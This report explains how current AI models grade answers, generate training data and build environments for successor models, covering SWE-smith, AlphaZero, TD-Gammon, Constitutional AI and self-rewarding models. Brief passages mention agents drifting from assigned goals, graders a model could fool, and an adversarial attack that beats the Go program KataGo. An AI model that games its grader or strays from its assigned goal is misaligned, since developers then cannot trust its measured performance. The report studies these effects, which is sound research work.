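# How Current AI Models Grade, Generate Data and Build Environments to Train More Agentic Successors

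## What it means for one model to train the next

Developers train a large language model in stages. The model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing and code. Later stages, together called post-training, teach it to follow instructions, work through problems and use software tools. For some years people supplied most of the material for post-training by writing sample answers and marking the better answer in each pair. Existing models now do much of this work. In *Lecture 7* of his course on the subject, the researcher Nathan Lambert uses the term synthetic data for any training data that another AI model generated at least in part. He says the shift came with models as capable as GPT-4, since GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama 2 were not reliable enough to write or supervise training data. He estimates that a human preference judgement costs between $1 and $10 or more, while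 a model's costs less than a cent.

In this report, a *builder* is an existing model that supplies grades, examples or practice tasks, and its *successor* is the model that learns from them. The successor may be a different model or the next version of the builder.

### A repository with a failing test

Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at start-ups that sell to them, explain the parts of a training exercise with an example in which a model must fix a bug so that a failing automated test passes. The *environment* is the setting, here an operating system, a code repository (the folder that holds a program's files and their history), and tools for reading, editing and running code. The *task* is a prompt that states the objective, together with a *grader*, the program or model that scores each attempt. In this example, the grader runs the tests.

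A language model only produces text. The prompts, tools, memory and control code around it, which developers call the *scaffold*, turn that text into actions. In SWE-agent, a scaffold for repairing software, the model writes a short thought and one action at each turn, such as a file edit or a shell command. The scaffold carries out the action and returns the result. The full record of an attempt is a *trajectory*. The *policy* is the rule that turns what the agent has seen so far into its next action. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) writes it as π(aₜ | hₜ), the probability of action aₜ given the history hₜ of observations, actions and rewards up to that point. For a language model, the policy is the network itself, and training changes the policy by changing the network's weights.

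People used to prepare such tasks, write example solutions and score attempts. A model can take over each of these jobs. In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) used models to prepare tasks and to solve them. For each of 128 Python repositories, a model inside SWE-agent had up to 100 steps to install the code and get its test suite running, and a person then spent about eight minutes checking and tidying the result. To create bugs, Yang and colleagues asked a language model to add a mistake to a working function, or to rewrite a function from only its header and description, which broke something about a third of the time. They also had a model undo past fixes, altered code by fixed rules without a model, and combined small bugs into larger ones. They kept a bug only if it broke at least one test that had passed before, and a model then wrote the bug report. The set of 50,137 tasks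 cost $1,360, including reports for about 10,000 of them.

For the example solutions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a proprietary model from Anthropic, made 17,906 attempts at 8,686 of the tasks, and 36% of the attempts succeeded. Yang and colleagues kept at most three successful attempts per task, 5,016 in total, and trained Qwen 2.5 Coder Instruct 32B, a model with freely available weights, to imitate them. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, a human-curated set of 500 real software issues, rose by 33.4 points to 40.2%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 58.2% in the same scaffold.

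Bugs that a model introduces by accident can be more useful for training than bugs it writes on request. In a smaller comparison with equal numbers of trajectories, Yang and colleagues found that students trained on accidental bugs, made when the model rewrote functions, solved 8.8% of the benchmark, against 5.7% for students trained on deliberate ones. *BugPilot* (2025) similarly found that bugs coding agents introduced unintentionally gave results 2% better than deliberate ones, with half as many trajectories. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) takes bug patterns from real historical fixes and plants them in new code, and its bugs stayed varied even at 200 generations per file. A model can write practice tasks in these ways without being able to solve them reliably, but something must still confirm that each task is sound. In SWE-smith, the test suites did that.

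SWE-smith also used tests for scoring, but no short program can decide whether a web page looks right or an explanation is clear. For results like these, developers ask a language model to judge the result against a list of criteria, or train a *reward model*, which outputs a score in place of a human or expert judgement. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes a system in which models did all three jobs. An environment-building agent turned proposed code changes from GitHub into runnable repair tasks, and a separate pipeline planted bugs to make roughly 800,000 more. A larger coding model, Qwen3-Coder-480B-A35B-Instruct, produced trajectories. A judging model ranked candidate answers, and a model that reads images inspected screenshots of web pages. For programming problems without tests, the team's models wrote several candidate tests, and the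 team kept those on which most independently generated solutions agreed.

### Imitation and trial

The trajectories from Claude 3.7 Sonnet were used for *supervised fine-tuning*, which adjusts the student's weights to make each step of a given example more probable. When another model wrote the examples, this is also called *distillation*. Lambert distinguishes this everyday sense from a technical one, in which the student matches the teacher's full set of probabilities for every next token (a word or piece of a word). In *reinforcement learning*, the model makes its own attempts instead of copying examples, the grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

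Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares imitation and reinforcement learning to two ways of learning chess. Imitation is like watching a grandmaster, whose moves are all instructive but are made in positions a novice seldom reaches. Similarly, a student model that opens the wrong file may be in a situation that its teacher's trajectories do not contain. Reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach. The learner practices in positions it reaches itself, but the only feedback is the result, so it cannot tell which move lost the game.

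Lambert quantifies this effect with a result from imitation learning theory. If a student departs from its teacher at a rate of ε per step in situations the teacher would meet, its expected loss over L steps can grow as fast as εL². If the student instead practices in the situations it reaches itself, with the teacher's corrections, the growth falls to εL. Doubling the task length can therefore quadruple the loss in the first case and double it in the second. Lambert treats this as an analogy for language models, whose errors are differences in probability, but it explains why long tasks are hard to teach from examples alone.

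Barber and Denain's interviewees say fine-tuning suits work where good trajectories are easy to produce but a reliable grader is hard to build. They say reinforcement learning needs a grader that the model cannot fool. It also needs tasks on which some attempts succeed and others fail, because it learns from the difference, so a task with a solve rate of 0% or 100% gives it nothing to learn from. Several interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested dropping a task once its solve rate reached about 70%. Many developers use both methods. The Qwen Team fine-tuned its model first and then applied reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning on software tasks, the average attempt grew from 50 turns to 130. The team interprets this as a sign that longer-range ability emerged, though more turns alone would not prove it.

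A mixture of the two has the student make the attempt and a teacher model score every token. Thinking Machines cites results for Qwen3 on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems. Qwen3 scored 74.4% with this method after 1,800 hours of processor time, against 67.6% with reinforcement learning after 17,920 hours. But the method trains the student to match the teacher's behaviour, so nothing in it pushes the student further, a limit that doesn't apply when a grader checks results instead.

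### Weak and strong agency

An *agent* is a system that chooses actions over several steps and adjusts them to what it observes. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) notes that even a thermostat qualifies under the traditional definition, so it is more useful to ask how agentic a system is. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) names four features that make a system more agentic: it can reach a goal without being told how, it affects the world without a person in between, it behaves as if its designers had trained it towards a measurable objective, and its decisions depend on one another over a long period. The paper gives the example of a literature review, where a search engine leaves the queries, reading and writing to the user, while a more agentic system takes the topic and does the searching and compiling itself.

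A *weakly agentic* system can do short tasks on request, but it needs outside scaffolding and close supervision for longer ones, and an early mistake tends to spoil the attempt. A *strongly agentic* system can plan and pursue a goal over long tasks in changing conditions. It needs little supervision, detects its errors, and recovers from them. Real systems fall at many points between the two.

Task length is the easiest part to measure. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) timed skilled people on a range of tasks and found the task length, in human time, at which a model succeeds half the time. For OpenAI's o3, this "time horizon" was around 110 minutes. The paper attributes the growth in time horizon across models mainly to greater reliability, adaptation to mistakes, logical reasoning and tool use, so length and recovery from error are hard to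 separate.

Supervision is a more awkward measure of agency, because how much an agent gets is partly its designer's choice. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a designer lets an agent operate without its user. By this definition, a program that can only call a calculator but runs unattended all day has more autonomy than a capable agent that must ask before every action. The way a model is used can therefore understate its ability. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the median stretch of work in its coding product, Claude Code, lasted about 45 seconds, and that the 99.9th percentile was a little over 45 minutes in January 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated time horizon of nearly five hours. Anthropic warns that the first two figures measure the model's running time, while the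 time horizon measures how long a person would need, but it concludes that people give models less latitude than the models could handle. Whether a system's agency is weak or strong therefore depends on how much supervision it needs, rather than how much it is given.

A model's measured agency also depends on its scaffold. Yang and colleagues collected results in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33.6% of SWE-bench Verified in SWE-agent and 53.0% in OpenHands, another scaffold. Any claim about a builder's agency therefore needs to specify the scaffold it used.

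### Competence and goals

None of this requires a system to have goals of its own. In the repair task the goal arrives with the prompt. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate a model's ability from its propensity to use that ability for a given goal, and they measure the propensity as

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) ÷ (full-ability score − random score).

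A model's goal-directedness is 0.6 if it earns 16 points on a task where random actions would earn 10 and full use of its ability would earn 20. Everitt and colleagues estimated the full-ability score from subtasks. For instance, they tested how well a model could judge the height of a block from noisy measurements, then asked it to build the tallest possible tower from such blocks. Models often took too few measurements in the larger task, although they had shown they could estimate heights well. Most of the eight models, all from early 2025 or before, fell short of full goal-directedness on at least one task.

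Persistence is a separate matter. *Technical Report* (2025), an evaluation of goal drift, found that every agent in its tests tended to stray from its assigned goal in long tasks with competing pressures. Such results need careful interpretation because, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out, an agent that keeps failing may simply lack the ability to succeed. In all this work, someone else also set the goal. A system would have a goal of its own if it kept to that goal across tasks without instruction, or against instruction. A successor that works competently for ten hours has become more agentic in the sense that matters here, whether or not it has such a goal.

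### The question and the cases

A developer or government worried about strongly agentic systems might try to keep existing systems weakly agentic by limiting them to short tasks and few tools and having a person approve each step. These limits would restrict what existing systems do, but they would not by themselves stop anyone from making strongly agentic systems if weakly agentic ones can supply what is needed to train them.

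SWE-smith gives some support to the idea that a model can help train a more agentic successor. Asking a model to put a mistake into a function takes one prompt and costs 0.38 cents on average, and ordinary code written by people combined thousands of these small jobs into a training set. But the example solutions came from a model that worked for up to 75 steps at a time and was better at these tasks than its student became. It is no surprise that a stronger model can improve a weaker one, so the main question, whether a model can build the training for a successor more agentic than itself, remains open.

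Ten cases are relevant to how one model trains the next, from AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, to agents that run the post-training of other models. Each has a published method and results. They cover grading, writing examples and building environments, and two concern failures: the decay that can follow repeated training on generated data, and flaws that pass from a model to its successor. The selection leans towards games, mathematics and code, where answers are easiest to check, so success in these cases is weaker evidence about work that is hard to check.

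Three facts matter in every case. The first is who or what decided that an attempt was good, which is the source of the training signal. In SWE-smith, models wrote the bugs and the solutions, but the training signal came from test suites already in the repositories. The second is how much the builder did on its own, taking into account its scaffold and the people who checked its work. The third is whether the successor surpassed the builder, which requires a fair baseline to establish. Qwen3-Coder-Next reached a rating of 2100 on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, 300 points above the larger model that had produced its trajectories. But the general model Qwen3-Next, built on the same base, already had a rating of 1875, so a quarter of that lead may not be due to the builder.

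## AlphaZero: learning from games against itself

In self-play training, a system supplies its own opponents or tasks. In a board game, the current version of a player (the builder) produces games, and the next version (the successor) learns from them. The best-known self-play programs started with random moves, so their later strength cannot have come from copying a stronger player.

### TD-Gammon

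An early success was TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro developed at IBM in the early 1990s. Backgammon players roll dice, race their pieces in opposite directions, and send back any lone enemy piece they land on. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a small neural network that estimated from a position how likely each side was to win. The program played both sides, scoring the position that each legal move would lead to and choosing the best. Because the network's weights were random at the start, early games could last several thousand moves, compared with 50 or 60 in a game between people.

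The result of a long game gives little guidance about any single move. Temporal-difference learning gets more out of each game by comparing successive estimates. If the estimate jumps from one position to the next, the earlier estimate was probably too low, and the program can raise it without waiting for the end. Tesauro's update rule is

w(t+1) − w(t) = α × [Y(t+1) − Y(t)] × Σ λ^(t−k) ∇Y(k), summed over k from 1 to t.

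Here w stands for the network's weights, Y(t) for its estimate at position t, and α for a small learning rate. The gradient ∇Y(k) measures how much a small change in each weight would alter the estimate at position k. λ, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how far back the correction extends to earlier positions.

Suppose the network gives White a 50% chance of winning and, one move later, 60%. The error is 0.10. If a weight has a gradient of 0.5 at the current position and 0.4 at the one before, with α = 0.1 and λ = 0.7, the sum is 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.78, so the weight rises by 0.1 × 0.10 × 0.78 = 0.0078. This raises the 50% estimate by about 0.4 percentage points, and changes to the other weights raise it further. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate. Only this final update uses information about who won, and over many games the updates carry that information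 back to earlier positions.

Tesauro's best network using only the raw board as input reached a strong intermediate level after 200,000 games. *Applications and Case Studies*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, gives the figure as 300,000. The network was about as good as Neurogammon, Tesauro's previous program, which had learned from expert games. He then added the board features he had designed by hand for Neurogammon, so the later versions contained human knowledge. TD-Gammon 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against world-class players. Version 2.1, after 1.5 million training games, lost by one point over 40 games to Bill Robertie, a former world champion. Experts had played certain opening rolls the same way for some 30 years, but TD-Gammon's analysis favoured a different move, and almost all tournament players adopted it.

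### How much the dice helped

Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, argued that much of the success came from backgammon itself. They started a similar network with all 3,980 weights at zero and trained it without temporal-difference learning. Their program added random noise to the weights and had the altered network play a few games against the original. If the altered network won enough of them, the program moved the original's weights 5% of the way towards the altered ones. After 100,000 rounds, the network won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences. Their best network won about 45%.

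If such a crude method works, the game must be unusually easy to learn by self-play. Pollack and Blair noted that dice force the players into varied positions and give the weaker side a chance. When their network played itself, the probability of winning typically stayed between 15% and 85% while the opposing pieces could still meet, so there was something to learn from almost every move. In a game without dice, two copies of the same player can settle into a narrow style or play for draws without exposing each other's faults. Pollack and Blair called these traps "mediocre stable states".

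Tesauro (1998) replied in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"* that their players were much weaker than his. His comparable network from 1992 won almost 56% of its games against Pubeval. He estimated the difference at 400 to 550 rating points, roughly the gap between an average player and a world-class one. When he repeated their experiment, the network's weights stayed so small that it could do little more than add up a fixed value for each piece based on its location, regardless of where the other pieces were.

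The learning rule therefore mattered a lot. But in 1995 Tesauro himself had credited the dice with varying the positions, ensuring that even random games end, and making the chance of winning change smoothly from one position to the next. Their exchange left open whether self-play could reach the same level in a game without dice.

### AlphaGo Zero

Go is a game without dice in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 board. Each tries to surround territory and capture enemy stones by enclosing them. AlphaGo, a program from the AI laboratory DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 after first learning from human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games.

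AlphaZero's network takes a board position and returns p, a probability for each possible move, and v, an estimate of the game's result. A v of +1 means a win for the player to move, and −1 means a loss.

A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search then looks for something better than p. It runs many simulations, each of which follows a line of play from the current position. At every step, the simulation takes the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move, and U is a bonus for exploration:

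U = k × P × √(visits to all moves here) ÷ (1 + visits to this move),

where P is the network's probability for the move and k is a constant. The bonus steers the search towards moves with a high P, but it shrinks with each visit, so a move that leads to bad positions soon loses out to others. When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the search, the network evaluates it, and the search adds this value to the averages along the path. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move, which took about 0.4 seconds. The number of visits to each move then gives a new set of probabilities, π, and the program picks its move from π.

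For example, the network might give 30% to move A and 70% to move B, but the simulations that follow B repeatedly lead to a capture by the opponent. The search could end with 1,200 visits to A and 400 to B, so π is 75% for A and 25% for B. The search corrects the network using only the rules of the game and the network's estimates of later positions.

Both sides play this way until the game ends and the rules determine the winner, z, again +1 or −1. The program stores every position with its π and z, and training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

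l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖².

The term (z − v)² penalises a wrong forecast of the result. If the network predicts v = 0.2 and the player wins, this term is 0.64. The term −πᵀ log p is smallest when the network's probabilities equal those of the search. In the example, it falls from 0.99 to its minimum of 0.56 once the network gives 75% to A. The last term, c‖θ‖², keeps the weights small. The next round of search starts from the improved probabilities and values, so it finds even better moves and produces better targets.

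Silver and colleagues added randomness to make up for the lack of dice. For the first 30 moves of a game, the program picked each move at random, in proportion to how often the search had visited it, instead of always taking the most visited one. It also added noise to the move probabilities at the start of each search. A new network took over generating games only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against the best network so far, so that a bad update would not spoil the data.

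The first run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. The resulting player beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. A second run, with a larger network, took 40 days and 29 million games, and its player beat AlphaGo Master 89 to 11. Master had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. It used the same algorithm and network design but started from human games and hand-made features. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict expert moves. It predicted them more accurately than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training.

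### Why the targets are better than the player

Silver and colleagues measured how much of this strength came from the search. They rated the players on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. AlphaGo Zero scored 5,185, while the same network without search, always playing its most probable move, scored 3,055. If the scale holds over a gap that large, the network alone should win fewer than one game in 100,000 against the full program.

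The search can be so much stronger than the network that guides it because it follows the consequences of a move with the exact rules. It also averages many estimates, and *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) suggests that their errors tend to cancel. With 1,600 simulations per move, a weak player can therefore record better moves than it would choose without searching. Training gives the network part of this improvement even when it plays without the search. AlphaGo Zero's network alone came close to AlphaGo Fan, an earlier complete program that scored 3,144 with a search running on 176 graphics processors.

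The network alone never played as well as the network with search. Each new network beat the old one when both used search, but without search it could remain far weaker than the player that produced its training data. Whether the successor surpassed its builder therefore depends on whether both are compared using search.

### Chess and shogi

AlphaZero applied the method to chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go. The 2017 paper describes a simpler loop than AlphaGo Zero's. AlphaZero always used its latest network to produce games, without the 55% test. It did not use the symmetry of the Go board, which had given AlphaGo Zero eight versions of every position. It also estimated the expected result instead of the chance of winning, because chess and shogi allow draws. With 800 simulations per move, training took 44 million games in chess, 24 million in shogi and 21 million in Go.

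*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports the final results of AlphaZero's matches against a leading program in each game. AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program with hand-crafted evaluation rules, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest. It won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, a champion shogi program. In Go, a player from a new 13-day training run won 61% of its games against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. AlphaZero searched about 60,000 chess positions a second, against Stockfish's 60 million, and still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. Independent training runs reached similar strength, so the result did not depend on a lucky start.

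People supplied the rules, the learning algorithm, the way the board was encoded for the network, and 5,000 specialised processors to generate games. The rules decided who won each game, and that result was the training signal. The builder began with no skill, and the finished player could plan over a whole game without supervision. But this agency was narrow, as Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. AlphaZero thus shows that a builder can train a successor more skilled than itself, but that successor improved only at one fixed task.

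### Expert iteration

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) describes the general form of this loop, called expert iteration. It needs a fast *apprentice*, usually a neural network, and a slow *expert*, usually a search that the apprentice guides. The apprentice plays games to produce positions. The expert works out a good move for each position, and a new apprentice learns to imitate those moves. The new apprentice then guides the search, which makes the expert stronger. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) places AlphaZero in the same family, with tree search as the step that improves the policy.

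Anthony and colleagues tested the steps separately in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. They started with a plain tree search that ran 10,000 simulations per move without a network. A network trained on 400,000 of its moves roughly matched it, winning 87 of 162 games without any search. A search guided by this network beat the plain search in 97% of games. The network made the search about half as fast, but the extra time explains little of the difference, since doubling the plain search's simulations gave a win rate of only 56%.

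The network's strength also depends on what it is trained to imitate. Anthony and colleagues found that a network trained on each move's share of the search's visits was about 50 Elo points stronger than one trained only on the move the search chose, although both predicted that move about equally well. The shares show which alternatives were nearly as good, so the network learns to avoid the most serious mistakes first.

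The gain from each round depends on how much better the expert is than the apprentice and how much of that advantage the new apprentice learns. If the extra computation stops producing better moves, the loop stalls. A scaffold that improves a language model's answers could replace tree search as the expert, as in FireAct, which trains a model on the runs of a scaffolded one. But it is hard to find an expert that outperforms its apprentice as reliably as tree search does in board games.

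### What games provide and open-ended tasks lack

Tree search works because a program can compute exactly what position follows each move. In an open-ended task, such as running a sales campaign, nobody can write down how customers will respond. Tesauro raised this limit in 1995, noting that a game program acts by choosing the next position, while a robot may have to learn how its motor commands change the world. An agent can still try an action and see what happens, but it can't compare 1,600 futures before each step. Software is in between, because an agent can run code and observe the result, but not how users will react to it.

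The rules of a game also score every attempt correctly and automatically, though the designers still had to choose the scoring rule with care. AlphaGo Zero trained with Tromp-Taylor scoring because the rules people use do not give a definite score if a game stops before the players have settled who owns which territory. In programming, by contrast, a test suite can accept a program that is wrong in some untested way. A research plan or a business strategy may be scored only by someone's judgement or by a result that arrives years later.

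A game program can also start again as often as its processors allow. If each game took an hour, the 29 million games of AlphaGo Zero's longer run would take about 3,300 years one after another. Developers can shorten the wait by running many copies of a software environment at once, but an agent can't restart a failed negotiation. Tesauro gave the example of trading, where a program may have only a fixed amount of market history to learn from.

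Finally, self-play provides an opponent of the right strength at every stage. Pollack and Blair compared this with training against fixed opponents. The learner improved quickly at first against a weak opponent but then tapered off, and it improved very slowly against a strong one until it began to win. Self-play outperformed both because it kept the learner's chance of winning near 50%. This solves the problem that Barber and Denain's interviewees described for language models, which learn nothing from tasks they always solve or never solve. Most open-ended tasks have no opponent, so something else must supply harder tasks as the agent improves. Self-play SWE-RL tries to do this for programming by having a model create software bugs for itself to fix.

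### Gaps that self-play leaves

An opponent that is a copy of the learner also has the learner's blind spots. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacker trained specifically to beat KataGo, an open-source Go program that learned by self-play and plays better than any human. The attacker led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring, a danger KataGo did not detect in time. The attacker won 973 of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move, more than twice as many as AlphaGo Zero used in training.

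This is probably because strong players seldom build such rings against each other, so KataGo's own games had taught it little about them. Pollack and Blair had warned of this kind of narrowness in 1998. Randomness in the opening moves and the search did not remove the problem. KataGo's rating against similar programs did not reveal it either, because such ratings measure strength only in positions those programs tend to reach. A successor can therefore beat every earlier version of itself and still lose to a player unlike any of them.

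KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. The original attacker then won none of 400 games against the updated network at 600 simulations per move, and 118 of 2,000 when the network played without search. After further training, the attacker beat the updated networks too, with a ring in a different part of the board. The developer added positions from newer attacks in February 2024. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that another attacker, which used a bigger ring, won 56% of its games against the May 2024 network, even though KataGo ran 65,536 simulations per move. That win rate is lower than the original attacker's, so training on known attacks may have narrowed the weakness but has not removed it.

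## Constitutional AI: a model as the judge of answers

Unlike a board game, a question about medicine or crime has no rules that decide whether an assistant answered it well. Developers first dealt with such questions through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model trains to earn high scores from the reward model. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method, developed at Anthropic, that replaces part of this human judgement with a model's. It trains an assistant to be harmless without human labels for harm. Instead, people wrote a "constitution", a short list of principles in plain English, with 16 for each of the method's two stages.

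### Rewriting answers

The first stage starts with a model trained on human feedback only to be helpful, so it tended to go along with harmful requests. Bai and colleagues gave it 182,831 prompts meant to provoke bad answers. Crowdworkers had written 42,496 of them, and a model generated the rest. In one example, a user wants to break into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. When instructed to identify what was harmful in its answer, the model replies that the break-in would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. When instructed to rewrite the answer, it advises against the break-in. The model critiqued and rewrote its answer four times for each prompt, with a principle drawn at random each time.

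Bai and colleagues then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the original prompts paired with the rewritten answers. They left the criticism out of these examples, so the new model learned to give the better answer straight away. They also mixed in ordinary helpful answers to keep the model helpful.

The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but the first rewrite usually removed most of the harm. When Bai and colleagues skipped the criticism and asked directly for a rewrite, small models did worse, while large ones did about as well as they had with it. A large model could therefore supply useful examples even when it described the original answer's faults poorly.

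### Comparing answers

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt. A separate feedback model, usually one with no training beyond text prediction, receives the conversation, the two answers marked A and B, and one principle. For example, one principle is to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". Suppose A recommends the wifi app and B explains why the break-in is wrong. The feedback model might assign a probability of 10% to "A" as its next word and 90% to "B", and these probabilities become the label for the pair.

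A reward model (Bai and colleagues call it a preference model) learns from many such labels. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, give the standard loss for one comparison as

L = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the reward model's score, x is the prompt, y₁ is the preferred answer and y₂ is the other one. The function σ turns Δ, the score of y₁ minus the score of y₂, into a probability that y₁ is better. If the label is a probability p instead of a definite choice, the loss becomes −p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ). With p = 0.9, the loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal and reaches its minimum of 0.33 when y₁ scores about 2.2 points more than y₂, because σ(2.2) is about 0.9.

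Bai and colleagues trained their reward model on 182,831 comparisons about harm made by the feedback model and 135,296 comparisons about helpfulness made by humans. They then used it to train the assistant by reinforcement learning.

"Constitutional AI" also tested having the feedback model reason step by step before choosing. This made its choices more accurate, but it also pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1, and assistants trained on those labels gave more extreme answers. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% worked better. In the formula, a label of 99% corresponds to a difference of 4.6 points between two answers, while a label of 60% corresponds to only 0.4.

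In the 2022 tests of models with up to 52 billion parameters, crowdworkers judged the resulting assistants less harmful than assistants trained on human judgements of harm, with little loss of helpfulness. The new assistants almost never evaded sensitive questions, while the older ones often refused to answer them. The comparison was not quite even, because Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers to prefer a reasoned objection to an evasive one, but the older assistants had learned from judgements that probably rewarded evasion. Part of the advantage may therefore come from a clearer statement of what the developers wanted, which is easier to change in a list of principles than in tens of thousands of human labels.

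### AI feedback against human feedback

Lee and colleagues compared AI and human feedback more directly. They trained one reward model on people's choices and another on the choices of PaLM 2 Large, a Google model, and used each to train the much smaller PaLM 2 Extra-Small. Human raters preferred the AI-feedback model's summaries to those of a baseline trained only with supervised fine-tuning 71% of the time, and preferred the human-feedback model's summaries to the baseline's 73% of the time. For helpful conversation, the figures were 63% and 64%. The difference between AI and human feedback was not statistically significant on either task. On prompts that invited harm, the raters judged 88% of answers harmless after AI feedback, 76% after human feedback and 64% for the baseline.

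Both kinds of training made summaries longer, and raters tend to favour length. After a statistical correction for this, the two win rates for summaries fell to 59% and 61%, so AI and human feedback remained close. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

The reward model for summaries trained on AI preferences agreed with people's choices on new pairs 74.2% of the time, compared with 79.3% for the one trained on human preferences, but training with either one led to equally good summaries. Agreement with people on individual pairs is therefore an imperfect guide to how useful a reward model will be in training.

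In these tests the judge was larger than the model it trained, so the gains might have been a form of distillation. Lee and colleagues then used a judge the same size as the trained model, and raters still preferred the resulting summaries to the baseline's 68% of the time. In the strictest test, on helpful conversation, the judge was an exact copy of the model at the start of training. It scored each answer from 1 to 10. In comparisons of single replies, raters preferred the trained model to this starting model 66% of the time.

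### One model that answers and judges

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) repeated this loop and let the judge change along with the model. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to score an answer. The model produced the scoring examples itself, but the researchers kept only those that agreed with human rankings.

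In each round, the model wrote four answers to every new prompt and scored each answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5. Yuan and colleagues paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one and trained the model on these pairs by direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the preferred answer without a separate reward model. The first round used 3,964 pairs and the second used 6,942.

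GPT-4 compared the model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo on 805 prompts. The model won 9.9% of the comparisons before the two rounds, 15.4% after the first and 20.4% after the second. It also became a slightly better judge. Its agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% of pairs to 80.4% and then 81.7%, although neither round added new examples of judging.

Longer answers may again explain some of the apparent gain, as the average length more than doubled. In a blind test on 50 prompts, Yuan and colleagues themselves judged the answers and also favoured the later versions. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two rounds. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the method mainly helped the model use its existing knowledge, and they expected the improvement to level off.

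Such a loop can work partly because recognising a good answer may be easier than writing one, a difference known as the *generation-verification gap*. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simplified loop in which the reward is the log-probability that the model assigns to its own answer. This reward makes the model's likely answers even more likely, which can make the model more consistent. Unlike the game results in AlphaZero's training, it therefore cannot correct an error the model makes consistently.

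### Written rubrics as rewards

A judge asked for a single overall score must decide what matters. More recent methods give it a *rubric*, a list of criteria specific to the question. Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says that rubric rewards grew out of the earlier use of AI judges to label preferences, and that they extend reinforcement learning to questions without checkable answers.

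Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had OpenAI models write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions, using a reference answer as a guide. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, then judged the attempts of Qwen2.5-7B. In one version, the reward is the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets:

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ ÷ Σ wⱼ,

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 otherwise. An essential criterion has a weight wⱼ of 1.0, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3, while avoiding a common mistake counts for 0.9. If a rubric has one criterion of each kind and the answer misses only the important one, the reward is 2.2 ÷ 2.9, or 0.76. Giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one rating from 1 to 10 worked better still.

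Gunjal and colleagues compared several kinds of reward on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations. A model trained on ratings made without a rubric scored 23.9%. The score rose to 32.0% with rubrics that a model wrote without a reference answer, 35.9% with rubrics that a model wrote using one, and 34.8% with rubrics written by people. A model could therefore write rubrics about as useful as people's if it had a good reference answer. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing, so the scores may partly reflect its biases. But rubric training also improved results by up to 7%, in relative terms, on multiple-choice science questions, where a judge's biases matter little.

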